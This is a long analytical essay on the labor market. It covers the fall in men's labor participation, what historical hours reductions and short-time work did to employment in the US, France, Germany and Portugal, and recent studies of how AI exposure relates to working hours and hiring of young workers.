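Comparing generations makes the decline look steeper. Lee and colleagues compared men at the same ages and found that, among those without bachelor's degrees, men born in the late 1980s and early 1990s had participation rates about 7 percentage points lower than men born in 1966 and 1967. Among men with bachelor's degrees, the gap was about 3 points.

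Participation is a poor guide for men under 25, because many who are not working are studying. AIBM instead looks at the share of young men who are not in school, working, or looking for work. That share doubled from 4 percent in 1990 to 8 percent in 2024. It is still small, but the unemployment rate excludes these men.

Lately the decline has paused. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites research finding that, after adjusting for aging, men were about as likely to be in the labor force in 2025 as before the pandemic. In April 2026, 87 percent of men aged 25 to 54 had a job, according to AIBM.

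### Disability, vanishing jobs or video games?

In surveys, prime-age men who are out of the labor force cite illness and disability more than any other reason. AEI calculates that rising disability accounts for 41 percent of the fall in prime-age men's employment between 1967 and 2019. The share was largest from 1967 to 1979, at 59 percent, and was less than a quarter after 2000. AEI argues that a richer country could afford disability benefits and pensions, which let people take their extra leisure by leaving work altogether instead of working shorter weeks.

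AIBM reasonably replies that a man's stated reason for not working may not be what pushed him out. Someone with a bad back may keep a job for years and report a disability only after the plant closes. AIBM concludes that, apart from aging, the strongest explanations since 2000 are import competition and automation, which reduced the demand for men without degrees. It treats disability benefits, imprisonment and minimum wages as smaller causes.

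Wages can help distinguish the two kinds of explanation. If less-skilled men had left work because life without it had become more attractive, employers would have had to offer more to those who remained, and the relative pay of less-skilled men would have risen. If employers had needed fewer of them, it would have fallen. Kuhn and Lozano found that between 1980 and 2001 the real earnings of the top fifth of male earners rose while those of the bottom three fifths fell. Price indexes overstated inflation in those years, so the bottom group's real earnings may not have fallen, but the gap still widened because the same index applies to everyone. The evidence therefore points to weaker demand for less-skilled men, at least in that period.

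The best-known argument on the other side concerns video games. The economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst found that after 2000 men in their twenties cut their working hours more than older men did, and spent much of the added free time on games and other recreational computing. That alone proves little about whether games caused the drop, since people who lose their jobs also have more free time to fill.

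They therefore tried to estimate how much gaming would have increased from the extra free time alone. They call gaming a leisure luxury for young men, meaning that it takes up a more than proportional share of any additional free time. Suppose young men gain five hours a week and, based on their past behavior, would be expected to spend two of them on games. If gaming actually rises by four hours, the other two suggest that games have become more attractive, which raises the wage at which a job seems worth taking. They estimate that better games and computers explain part, but not all, of the extra fall in young men's working hours.

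The method is clever, but it can give the wrong answer for young men who are short of money. Someone with poor job prospects who lives with his parents may switch to gaming because it costs little per hour, and the calculation would count that as an improvement in games. The timing also limits how much games can explain, since men's participation has been falling since 1948. Lee and colleagues also find that women without bachelor's degrees in the younger generations participate less after age 30 than women born in the 1960s did, which a shift toward gaming among young men can't explain. AIBM lists better leisure technology among the influences that are hard to measure and that researchers disagree about. Games probably made joblessness easier to bear for some young men and kept a few from looking for work, but weaker demand for labor is the better-supported explanation for the larger decline.

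### A divide older than generative AI

Long work weeks became more common among well-paid men from about 1970 and began to become less common around 2007. Less-educated men have been dropping out of work for at least half a century. All three trends began before generative AI.

The old trends therefore set the baseline. Prime-age men's participation fell 3 points in 25 years, or about 0.12 points a year. At that pace it would drop by another 0.6 points between 2025 and 2030, to a little over 88 percent, even without AI. The share of young men who are neither studying nor working nor looking for work has also grown by about 0.12 points a year, which would add roughly half a point by the end of the decade. Numbers like these in 2030 would be a continuation of the old pattern. Shorter workweeks among managers would be equally ambiguous, because their weeks were already getting shorter before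 people had chatbots.

In a recent break from the pattern, college-educated men aged 22 to 27 have lost much of their once clear advantage in finding work, and their unemployment rate now approaches that of men the same age without degrees. AIBM dates the shift to the last five to ten years, so at least some of it may predate employers' use of generative AI. Identifying the cause would require knowing which occupations stopped hiring.

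AIBM names automation among the main causes of the decline since 2000, so part of that decline is probably displacement. The machines were mostly industrial, and most of the men they displaced had no degree. Further losses among these men could come from more industrial machines, and participation rates alone would not distinguish that from the effect of AI.

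## When less labor is needed, are hours shared or jobs cut?

Campaigners have argued since the nineteenth century that shorter hours would cure unemployment as well as overwork. According to Whaples, Ira Steward, who led the American campaign for an eight-hour day after the Civil War, thought a shorter day would end unemployment, partly because people with more free time would want to buy more. The argument returned in the Depression, and again in Europe when unemployment began to rise around 1975. Hunt (1998), in *Hours Reductions as Work-Sharing*, attributes its popular appeal to the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do.

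The number of hours that employers want depends on what an hour costs them and how much they can sell, so a shorter week doesn't always spread the work over more people. Economists call the belief that the amount of work is fixed the lump-of-labor fallacy. If a shorter week makes each hour more expensive, firms will raise prices, sell less and buy more machines, so total hours will shrink. Employment can then fall even though everyone who still has a job works less.

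The objection is sound, but it doesn't mean, as people sometimes claim, that machines can't reduce the demand for labor. A car plant with orders for 800 cars this month has a nearly fixed amount of work to do in that time. If software does half of a firm's bookkeeping, the firm will want fewer bookkeepers at their current pay, even if there is eventually other work for them in the economy.

### What a shorter week costs

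Most campaigns for a shorter week ask for the same weekly pay, which raises the cost of each hour of labor. Suppose a firm has 35 employees who each work 40 hours a week for $800, or $20 an hour. It buys 1,400 hours of labor a week. If a law cuts the week to 35 hours and weekly pay stays at $800, each hour costs $22.86, or 14 percent more. Buying the same 1,400 hours would then take 40 employees and cost $32,000 a week instead of $28,000.

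If weekly pay fell to $700, paying the 40 people would cost $28,000 a week, as before. The firm could create five jobs for little more than the added per-person costs, such as health insurance, but its existing employees would each lose $100 a week.

The firm will probably buy fewer than 1,400 hours at the higher hourly cost. The size of the drop depends on the elasticity of labor demand, the percentage fall in hours bought for each one percent rise in hourly cost. With weekly pay fixed, the number of workers is proportional to the length of the week raised to the power *e* − 1, where *e* is the elasticity.

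| Elasticity of labor demand | Hours the firm buys | Workers at 35 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a truly fixed amount of work) | 1,400 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1,310 | 37.4 |
| 1 | 1,225 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 1,146 | 32.7 |

A shorter week at full pay creates jobs only if the elasticity of labor demand is below 1. Estimates that hold a firm's output constant are usually well below 1, but higher costs also reduce the firm's sales, which makes the total elasticity larger.

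Shortening the standard week makes hiring even less attractive if the firm already uses overtime. Suppose each employee works 44 hours at $20 an hour, with time and a half after 40, and so costs $920 a week. If overtime starts after 35 hours instead and the basic rate stays the same, those 44 hours cost $970. A new worker now costs more, while an extra hour of overtime still costs $30. Hunt shows that employment falls unambiguously in this simple case. The prediction reverses for a firm that already wanted shorter weeks and kept people for 40 hours only because the standard required it.

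People may also get more done per hour when they are less tired. That lowers the cost of shorter hours, but if workers can do in 35 hours what they used to do in 40, the firm has no reason to hire more people.

### The Blue Eagle

The United States tried work-sharing on a large scale in the summer of 1933, when about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. The Roosevelt administration asked employers to sign the President's Reemployment Agreement, which capped the workweek at 35 hours. Firms that signed could display a Blue Eagle symbol, and officials urged consumers to shop only where they saw it. Nearly nine in ten establishments signed within a couple of months.

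The economists Price Fishback, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth measured the results with factory records from eight industries. They compared the jobs that disappeared above the hours limit with those that appeared just below it, according to *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024), a research summary from the American Economic Association. Employment was about 24 percent higher in August than in July. The gains faded after October, and within months many firms were ignoring the limit.

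The 24 percent is an upper bound because the method covers firms whose workweeks were near the limit, but not those with much shorter weeks, which may have lost workers as wages rose. Hourly wages grew 9.4 percent faster in the affected industries, but workers' incomes still fell, so employees paid for part of the new hiring themselves. The 1933 case is therefore closer to the $700 version of the example than to the $800 version. Later campaigns mostly ruled out pay cuts.

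### France tries it twice

In February 1982 the new Socialist government in France cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39. It required employers to keep monthly pay unchanged for minimum-wage workers and recommended the same for everyone else, and more than 90 percent of workers kept their pay. Crépon and Kramarz (2000), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39*, used the French labor force survey to compare people who had worked exactly 40 hours in March 1981 with similar people who already worked 36 to 39. Those on 40 hours were more likely to be out of work a year later, and the difference was larger than in earlier years. An extra 2 to 4 in every hundred of them lost their jobs.

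The president had imposed the cut sooner than his prime minister advised, so many firms had not finished negotiating by April, and 28 percent of people working 39 or 40 hours were still working 40. Crépon and Kramarz used this delay for a second test. Workers still on 40 hours in April were later at least 4.1 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs than those who had already moved to 39.

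These figures count people who lost jobs and leave out new hires. The hourly cost of minimum-wage staff had risen about 7.5 percent in a year. Firms had a particular reason to replace them, because a new hire on the minimum wage could be paid for 39 hours instead of 40. New hires therefore replaced some of the workers who lost jobs. Crépon and Kramarz estimate that job losses of about 8 percent among low-paid workers correspond to a net fall of roughly 2 percent a year in their employment.

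France tried again with a much larger cut in hours. A 35-hour week, announced in a 1998 law, became compulsory in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. Going from 39 hours to 35 at the same pay raises hourly pay by 11.4 percent. To soften the effect on employers' costs, the government cut payroll taxes for firms that shortened their week, with the largest cuts for low-paid workers.

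Estevão and Sá (2008), in *The 35-hour workweek in France*, compared employees of large and small firms before and after the law. They found no effect on total employment but more turnover, as firms shed workers who had become more expensive. In an earlier draft, *Are the French Happy with the 35-Hour Workweek?* (2006), they found that some people took second jobs, others moved to small firms where the limit did not yet apply, and firms replaced others with unemployed people who cost less. These responses suggest that many people did not want the shorter week, although survey answers in the 2008 version indicate that women may have gained from it.

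Chemin and Wasmer (2009), in *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy*, studied France's 35-hour week by comparing Alsace-Moselle with the rest of the country. Alsace-Moselle, which Germany ruled until 1918, has two more public holidays, and employers there counted them toward the required reduction in hours. The cut was therefore about a tenth smaller, yet employment changed much as it did elsewhere. Chemin and Wasmer took this as evidence that the law had not created jobs.

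But a tenth of a four-hour cut is only 24 minutes a week, too little to change employment noticeably, and even that difference may not have existed. When Godechot (2009) repeated the analysis in *L'Alsace-Moselle peut-elle décider des 35 heures ?*, he found a coding error in firm size and a sample that included people who commuted across the border to jobs outside French law. After he corrected both problems, hours had fallen by about as much in Alsace-Moselle as in the rest of France.

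The most informative study of the 35-hour week, *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026), compares firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 and had to switch in 2000 with firms that had 10 to 18 and did not. To separate the effects of the shorter week from those of the tax cuts, it uses the fact that firms with many full-time staff were more exposed to the change in hours, while firms with many low-paid staff received larger tax cuts.

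| Effect on firms that had to switch in 2000 | With the tax cuts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | no change | −4% |
| Total hours worked | −6% | −9.5% |
| Value added (output minus purchased inputs) | −1% | −1.6% |

The 4 percent is an average over all the firms that had to switch, and it understates the effect on firms that changed their hours because of the mandate. The mandate raised the share of firms on 35 hours by only about 35 percentage points, because some larger firms had not yet switched by 2001 and some small ones had switched voluntarily. Carry and colleagues' estimates imply that, without tax cuts, employment would have fallen by about 11 percent at the firms that switched because of the mandate.

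This helps explain why Estevão and Sá found no change in total employment. The state paid to replace the lost jobs, at a gross cost of 63 percent of a year's wage for each. The policy was meant to spread work more evenly, but the losses still fell on less-skilled employees, while the number of managers and professionals rose.

### Germany and Portugal

Nationwide cuts in working hours are hard to study because they leave no comparison group. But in Germany, hours fell industry by industry. The metalworkers' union IG Metall won a 38.5-hour week after a long strike in 1984 and a 35-hour week by 1995, and other industries followed at different times and by different amounts. The unions said shorter hours would reduce unemployment.

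Hunt compared industries and workers with larger and smaller cuts. Each hour cut from the standard week shortened the actual week by almost an hour, so employers added little overtime. Hourly pay rose 2 to 2.4 percent faster than in industries that made no cut, close to the 2.5 percent needed to make up for the shorter week. Wives worked about 12 minutes less a week for each hour cut from their husbands' standard week, which goes against the idea that families would make up the lost hours.

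In an early version of Hunt's *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, covering 1984 to 1989, each hour cut from the workweek raised employment by 0.3 to 0.7 percent, compared with the roughly 2.5 percent needed for full work-sharing. But in the published version, Hunt (1999) extended the data to 1994 and concluded that the shorter week may have reduced employment, though the estimates are imprecise.

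Portugal is the most favorable European case, and the most disputed. In 1990 its government, unions and employers agreed to reach a 40-hour week by 1995 through collective bargaining. Few industries did so, and in 1996 a new government cut the legal limit from 44 hours to 40 without offering firms tax cuts. Santos Raposo and van Ours (2010), in *How working time reduction affects jobs and wages*, found that workers whose hours fell became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, while their monthly pay stayed about the same. People who already worked less than 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs. In related work, they found that employment grew faster in the regions and industries that the law affected most.

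Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, found that firms affected by the law cut employment, mostly by hiring less, and also cut output. The findings about workers and firms are compatible, because existing employees can keep their jobs while firms hire fewer new people. Both are harder to reconcile with faster job growth across whole regions, and nobody has settled that disagreement.

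Firms that had moved to shorter weeks by collective agreement before the law became more productive without losing jobs or output. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2023), an earlier draft, shows that the firms that had not done so had faced growing demand for labor. The early movers were probably the ones that could shorten the week at little cost, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when a law covers all firms.

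### Five reforms at once

Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, pooled five national reforms to average out the peculiarities of each.

| Country | Year in force | Standard week | Workers affected | Help for firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1997–98 | 44 to 40 hours | over 60% | none |
| Italy | 1998 | 48 to 40 | 18% | none |
| France | 2000 | 39 to 35 | 80% | payroll tax cuts |
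| Belgium | 2002 | 40 to 38 | 33% | payroll tax cuts |
| Slovenia | 2003 | 42 to 40 | 21% | none |

The size of a legal change is a poor predictor of its effect. Italy's legal cut was the largest, but most Italian workers already had shorter weeks under collective agreements.

Batut and colleagues used data on 32 industries from 1995 to 2007 to compare, within each country, industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with industries where few did. Hours per worker fell 1.4 percent in the more exposed industries relative to the others. If firms had fully shared out the work, employment would have risen by about as much. The estimated change in employment was a fall of 2.6 percent, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero but precise enough to rule out full sharing. Total hours fell by 4 percent. Because the method compares industries within a country, it would miss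 any effect on the whole economy, such as more people looking for work because full-time jobs had become shorter.

None of the studies shows that a lasting cut in hours at full weekly pay reliably creates jobs. Without tax cuts, it probably destroys some. But the laws did shorten the working week, and output in France fell far less than hours did, so the laws look more useful for giving workers free time than for reducing unemployment.

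These cuts also have limited relevance to AI because governments imposed them on firms that still wanted the hours. If machines take over a tenth of a firm's work, the firm itself will want fewer hours and will have to choose between shorter weeks and fewer workers. Recessions are closer to that situation.

### Short-time work in 2009 and 2020

Under a short-time work scheme, an employer whose orders have fallen cuts hours instead of jobs, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's version, *Kurzarbeit*, normally pays 60 percent of the lost take-home pay, or 67 percent for parents. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 20 keeps about 80 percent of their usual take-home pay, while the employer pays wages for 20 hours. An hour of labor costs the firm little more than before, so the main objection to the French laws does not apply.

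German output fell by more than 5 percent in 2009, and about 1.5 million people were on short-time work at its peak, but unemployment hardly moved. American output fell less, but the US unemployment rate doubled from 5 percent at the end of 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009. In April 2020 about 6 million Germans were on short-time work, and Germany's unemployment rate rose by only about a percentage point that spring. The US rate jumped from 3.5 percent in February to nearly 15 percent in April, though most of the unemployed expected their employers to call them back.

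The scheme was only one reason Germany lost fewer jobs than expected in 2009. Jennifer Hunt, in later work with the economist Michael Burda, attributed about 40 percent of the difference to employers having hired cautiously in the preceding boom, which left them with fewer people to let go. Another part came from working-time accounts, in which employees bank extra hours in busy months and take them off in slack ones. Those accounts grew out of the earlier fight over the shorter week, when German employers accepted shorter hours in exchange for the flexibility to average them over several months.

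Short-time work makes most sense when the lost work will come back, because the subsidy is temporary and firms avoid the expense of laying people off and then finding and training replacements. If a firm with 100 employees who each take home $40,000 a year has a fifth less work and cuts everyone's hours by a fifth, replacing 60 percent of the lost pay costs the government $480,000 in a one-year slump. If software has permanently replaced the work, the government has to pay that amount every year to keep 100 people employed to do work that 80 could do.

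Workers also lose time they could spend moving to a firm that needs them. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's short-time work scheme after the 2008 crisis and found that it saved many jobs while hours were reduced. But weak firms were especially likely to use it, and when the slump dragged on, it slowed the movement of workers to stronger firms. Lasting automation would create the same situation. Such a scheme could still give people time to retrain, but only if it ended on a known date.

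### Four-day-week trials

Recent enthusiasm for shorter weeks relies mostly on trials in which companies volunteer to give employees a day off without cutting their pay. 4 Day Week Global's *4 Day Week 2023 Portugal Pilot Results* describes a typical trial. The companies had 332 employees, and 200 of them answered surveys both before the trial and three months into it. Their average week fell from 41.1 hours to 36.5, their anxiety scores fell 21 percent, and the share who found it hard to combine work and family fell from 46 percent to 8 percent.

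A full day off would have saved about eight hours, but people reported saving less than five. Two fifths of employees did not answer both surveys, and those who disliked the change may have been less inclined to reply. A larger 2025 study of 141 organizations in six countries also found less burnout, and it compared the results with 12 companies that had not made the switch.

Adding a comparison group doesn't remove the selection problem, because a company that expects a shorter week to cause chaos will not volunteer, and a company in trouble is unlikely to. In a column for CEPR, a European network of economists, Batut, Garnero and Tondini caution that voluntary experiments may not show the effects of a general cut in hours. The difference can be large. In Portugal, firms that shortened their week by agreement did well, while those that waited for the law lost jobs.

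Organizers of the four-day-week trials generally ask employees to produce as much in four days as they did before. If employees manage this, no work is left over for a new hire, so the trials also aren't work-sharing in the usual sense. But the trials are still relevant when AI makes the shorter week possible, because they let existing staff keep full pay while working less.

### Paying for shorter weeks with AI

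In October 2025 Democratic staff on the US Senate's labor committee published a report on AI and jobs that called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Senator Bernie Sanders, the committee's ranking member, had introduced a bill in 2024 to phase one in over four years by lowering the number of weekly hours after which overtime begins. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed the milder step of having governments encourage employers and unions to run trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, provided that output held up.

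Cutting the workweek from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay raises the cost of an hour by 25 percent, nearly twice the increase in the 35-hour example. The firm can afford this if each hour also produces 25 percent more. An accountant who earns $1,600 a week and finishes 40 hours of work in 32 costs the firm the same per tax return as before.

But the shorter week uses up the entire gain, leaving the firm nothing for higher pay, lower prices or profit. At the long-run hours elasticity of −0.15, a 25 percent rise in output per hour would shorten a 40-hour week by only about an hour and twenty minutes.

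AI also speeds up some jobs more than others. If accountants become 25 percent more productive and nurses 3 percent, a single legal limit of 32 hours would cost accounting firms almost nothing but raise a hospital's nursing cost per unit of care by about a fifth. The hospital would also need more nurses and might not be able to find them. Bargaining by industry, as in Germany, handles this better because each industry can shorten its week in line with its own productivity gains.

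Legislators elsewhere are shortening the week without reference to AI. Carry and colleagues list Chile's move from 45 hours to 40, Colombia's from 48 to 42, and Mexico's, under a 2026 law, from 48 to 40. All three keep weekly pay unchanged, and none includes tax cuts for employers. Spain's parliament blocked a shorter week in 2025, and a proposal is pending in Brazil. If hours per worker fall in Mexico or Chile over the next few years, the law will be the first explanation to check.

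### Why Germany shares and the United States lays off

Whether employers share hours or cut jobs probably depends most on how long they expect the fall in demand for labor to last. A firm that expects its orders to recover will keep people on shorter weeks, while a firm that has automated its billing department has little reason to. It also matters how the automated tasks are spread across jobs. If AI takes a fifth of the tasks from everyone in a team, each person can work four days instead of five. If it takes all the work of one occupation, the remaining staff can't easily share their jobs with the people who lost theirs, because a bookkeeper, for example, isn't trained to do a nurse's work.

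Someone also has to pay for the hours no longer worked. Employees can accept lower pay, as they partly did in 1933, the government can make up the difference, or the firm can cover it through higher productivity. When nobody does, the firm cuts jobs or stops hiring. Workers who already have jobs usually have more say in this than job seekers, and in Portugal job seekers were hurt most.

In Germany, several of these conditions favor sharing. When Hunt wrote, union contracts set pay and hours for about 90 percent of workers, though that share has since fallen considerably. Working-time accounts and *Kurzarbeit* (short-time work) give firms a cheap alternative to layoffs. In the United States, unions cover few private-sector workers and bargain firm by firm. About half of the states run short-time schemes, but few employers use them. American law also makes layoffs easy, and employer health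 insurance discourages firms from splitting one job between two people.

Workers' preferences are consistent with this. In a 1989 survey that Hunt cites, 33 percent of American workers wanted more hours and more pay, and only 6 percent wanted less of both. Among Germans, the figures were 13.5 and 10.1 percent.

Suppose AI reduced the hours employers want by 6 percent within a year in both Germany and the United States. If German firms responded as they did in 2009, an average week of 35 hours would shrink by about two hours, and nearly everyone would keep their job. In the United States, falling employment accounted for almost seven eighths of the drop in hours per person between 2007 and 2013. If the same split held, the share of American adults with a job would drop from 59.3 to 56.2 percent, and the average week would barely change. The same loss of hours would therefore be obvious in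 the jobs figures only in the United States.

The two would probably grow more alike if the work did not return. *Kurzarbeit* normally lasts no more than a year, though governments have extended it to two, and a German firm that still had too many workers when it ended would stop replacing those who left or retired. The lost work would then show up as fewer job openings instead of shorter weeks, and young Germans looking for a first job would be among the first affected.

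## What has happened to hours in jobs exposed to AI?

In the United States, the clearest change so far in jobs where AI can do much of the work is that employers are hiring fewer young people. The evidence on working hours is weaker and mixed. Time diaries suggest longer days in these jobs, the monthly household survey suggests slightly shorter weeks, and Danish tax records suggest no change.

Most of this research depends on a score for AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or already helps with. The most widely used score comes from researchers at OpenAI. They judged whether a language model would at least halve the time needed for each task the US Department of Labor lists under an occupation, without making the result worse. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that pass, with core tasks counting double.

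Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, sort American workers by this score. Cooks, cashiers and janitors score below 25 percent. Only 4 percent of the labor force scores above 75 percent, including software developers, bookkeepers and data entry clerks. The score measures what AI could do, so an occupation can score high even if few people in it use AI.

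### Where the saved time went

The strongest evidence that AI saves time comes from a randomized trial. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 firms for six months. A randomly chosen group received an AI assistant built into their existing email, meeting and writing software, and about 80 percent of them used it. In the second half of the trial, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and also worked less outside regular hours.

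Spending two fewer hours on email does not necessarily mean working two fewer hours. The drop in work outside regular hours matters more here, because it probably gave people more free time.

Time savings look smaller as a share of all working time. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots saved Danish users about 3 percent of their time on average, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. In South Korea, Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found that 51.8 percent of workers used generative AI for work and that it cut working time by 3.8 percent, which would be about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week.

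Korean workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job, which made the workday easier but not shorter. By contrast, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the latest version of a Danish study, reports that 85 percent of chatbot users put saved time into other tasks, about 30 percent spent longer on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. The shares overlap because people could do more than one of these. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and some Danes may not have wanted to tell their national statistics agency that they were taking longer breaks.

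Some of the saved time also went into work that AI created. About 8 percent of Danish users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots where employers did not promote the tools, compared with about 17 percent where employers did. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure people used AI properly. A tenth of the teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to what their students did with it.

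### Did the workweek change?

Humlum and Vestergaard could check whether people worked less because Statistics Denmark linked their survey to monthly records of everyone's pay, hours and occupation. They invited 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers in late 2024. The researchers compared chatbot users with nonusers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

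Users earned 4 to 9 percent more than nonusers, but the gap existed before ChatGPT and didn't grow afterward. Their recorded hours didn't change either. The estimates rule out an average effect on hours or pay larger than 2 percent by December 2024. (The 2025 version put the limit at 1 percent.) The results were the same for people who used chatbots every day or reported large time savings.

Users therefore can't have taken the whole 3 percent time saving as shorter recorded hours, but the latest version could have missed a reduction half that size, about 36 minutes a week.

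The records come from the tax authorities, so, like the US payroll survey, they probably don't show when salaried employees go home early. Comparing users with nonusers also can't detect a change that affects both groups equally. A large shared change is unlikely, though, because the 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark remained stable at about 20 percent.

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure worked 2.25 hours more a week than those at the 25th. It used time diaries from about 124,000 people between 2004 and 2023, excluding the technology sector. To measure exposure, the researchers had a GPT model compare the tasks of about 950 occupations with the most influential 1 percent of AI patents and rate each match from 1 to 10. They then added up the ratings over five years and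 ranked the occupations by percentile each year.

Much of that gap comes from differences between kinds of jobs. Computer systems managers and management analysts rank near the top, while dancers, barbers and meat packers rank near the bottom, and their hours would differ even without AI. When Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation only with its own past, the figure fell to 1.15 hours. That figure is for an occupation that climbs 50 places in the ranking, which few are likely to do. At the same rate, one that climbed ten places would gain about 14 minutes a week.

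Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of ChatGPT by comparing 2022 with 2023, using a separate score for exposure to generative AI. Workers in occupations at the 75th percentile of that score gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure, relative to those at the 25th percentile. The gain in work is more than a tenth of the sample's average 35.2-hour week and came within about a year of ChatGPT's release. A survey they cite found that only a third of organizations had adopted generative AI by then.

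An effect that large is hard to believe. Each person fills in a diary for a single day, so weekly figures are noisy, and two years of data can't show whether the gap was already widening before ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues argue that AI makes an hour of work more valuable and employees easier to monitor, while workers with little bargaining power can't turn the gain into time off. They find higher hourly wages in the occupations that AI complements, which supports the claim that an hour of work is more valuable but doesn't make the 2023 estimate more precise.

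The household survey is a better test because it is much larger. Ahn and Carollo, who are economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used 7.9 million responses from 2012 to 2026. They compared people of the same sex, age and education in the same month and industry. Before 2023, a worker whose occupation was one standard deviation more exposed worked 0.655 hours more a week. From 2023 on, the difference shrank by 0.140:

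*0.655 − 0.140 = 0.515 hours*

The extra time worked in more exposed jobs therefore fell from about 39 minutes a week to 31. Ahn and Carollo attribute the earlier gap to AI, but it more likely reflects the nature of office work, since language models can't have lengthened the work week in 2015. The relevant figure is the eight-minute change since then, which is statistically clear but tiny.

They also measured AI adoption by the share of job ads in each industry that ask for AI skills. Before 2023, workers in industries one standard deviation higher on this measure had workweeks about 18 minutes shorter. After 2023, the difference was only about 8 minutes. For someone whose job is high on both exposure and adoption, the changes associated with each nearly cancel out. If the diary estimate for 2023 were right, the household survey should show the workweek in exposed jobs lengthening by hours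 relative to other jobs, but it shows a relative decline of minutes.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the same household survey and found a somewhat larger drop in hours. They asked ChatGPT and Claude what percentage of each task AI could do at successive stages of its development, starting with the machine learning that came before ChatGPT. They measured an occupation's exposure as the increase in its score between the first stage and the third, when models could handle images as well as text. They compared 388 occupations between the winter of 2022–23 and the winter of 2024–25, adjusting for the kinds of people and tasks in each occupation.

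| Change that went with ten more points of exposure | ChatGPT's scores | Claude's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours in main job | −0.31 (0.15) | −0.18 (0.14) |
| Employment in the occupation, percent | −5.6 (2.0) | −8.5 (1.9) |
| Unemployment rate, points | +0.64 (0.26) | +0.68 (0.27) |
| Share working full time, points | −0.9 (0.6) | −0.5 (0.6) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors. A result less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The fall in hours, about 19 minutes a week, is just above that threshold with ChatGPT's scores and below it with Claude's. With either set of scores, the fall nearly disappears when Dominski and Lee drop their adjustments. They also warn that their standard errors are probably too small, because the public data leave out details of how the survey chooses households.

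The employment results are stronger and much larger than the results for hours per worker. Suppose an occupation has 100 people working 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours. Based on ChatGPT's scores, ten more points of exposure would leave about 94 people working 39.7 hours, or roughly 3,750 hours. Nearly nine tenths of the lost hours come from having fewer workers. Some of the missing workers may have moved to other occupations, so this doesn't measure how many people are out of work.

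Dominski and Lee ran the same comparison on nine earlier two-year periods and found no steady pattern, so a long-running trend probably doesn't explain their results.

### Fewer first jobs

The evidence on hiring is most detailed for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. The ratio between the two gives the study's main result:

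*0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81*

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in other jobs. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

The employment gap comes from hiring, not layoffs. After 2022, young people became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop in highly exposed occupations matched or exceeded the drop in the least exposed ones. Hiring rates in the two groups diverged over the same period. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

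Rising interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have reduced junior hiring. The best evidence for AI as a cause comes from Anthropic's data on its model Claude, which sort conversations by whether Claude does a task for the user or helps the user do it. In occupations where Claude more often did the task, young people's employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how often it did so. In occupations where Claude more often helped, employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this difference.

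Other results weaken the case that AI reduced young workers' employment. Their employment fell about 18 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, but the gap halves to 9 points after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. In the panel of firms that starts in 2021, the adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers note that education could be a rival explanation or part of how AI reduces employment, since AI may replace knowledge people learn in school. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT. The gap is larger in the ADP data, which include few small firms, than in national surveys.

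The ADP study provides little evidence on shorter weeks because its sample contains only full-time workers. If a firm cuts an employee from 40 hours a week to 36, the employee count doesn't change, but if it cuts them to 20, they drop out of the sample and appear to have lost their job.

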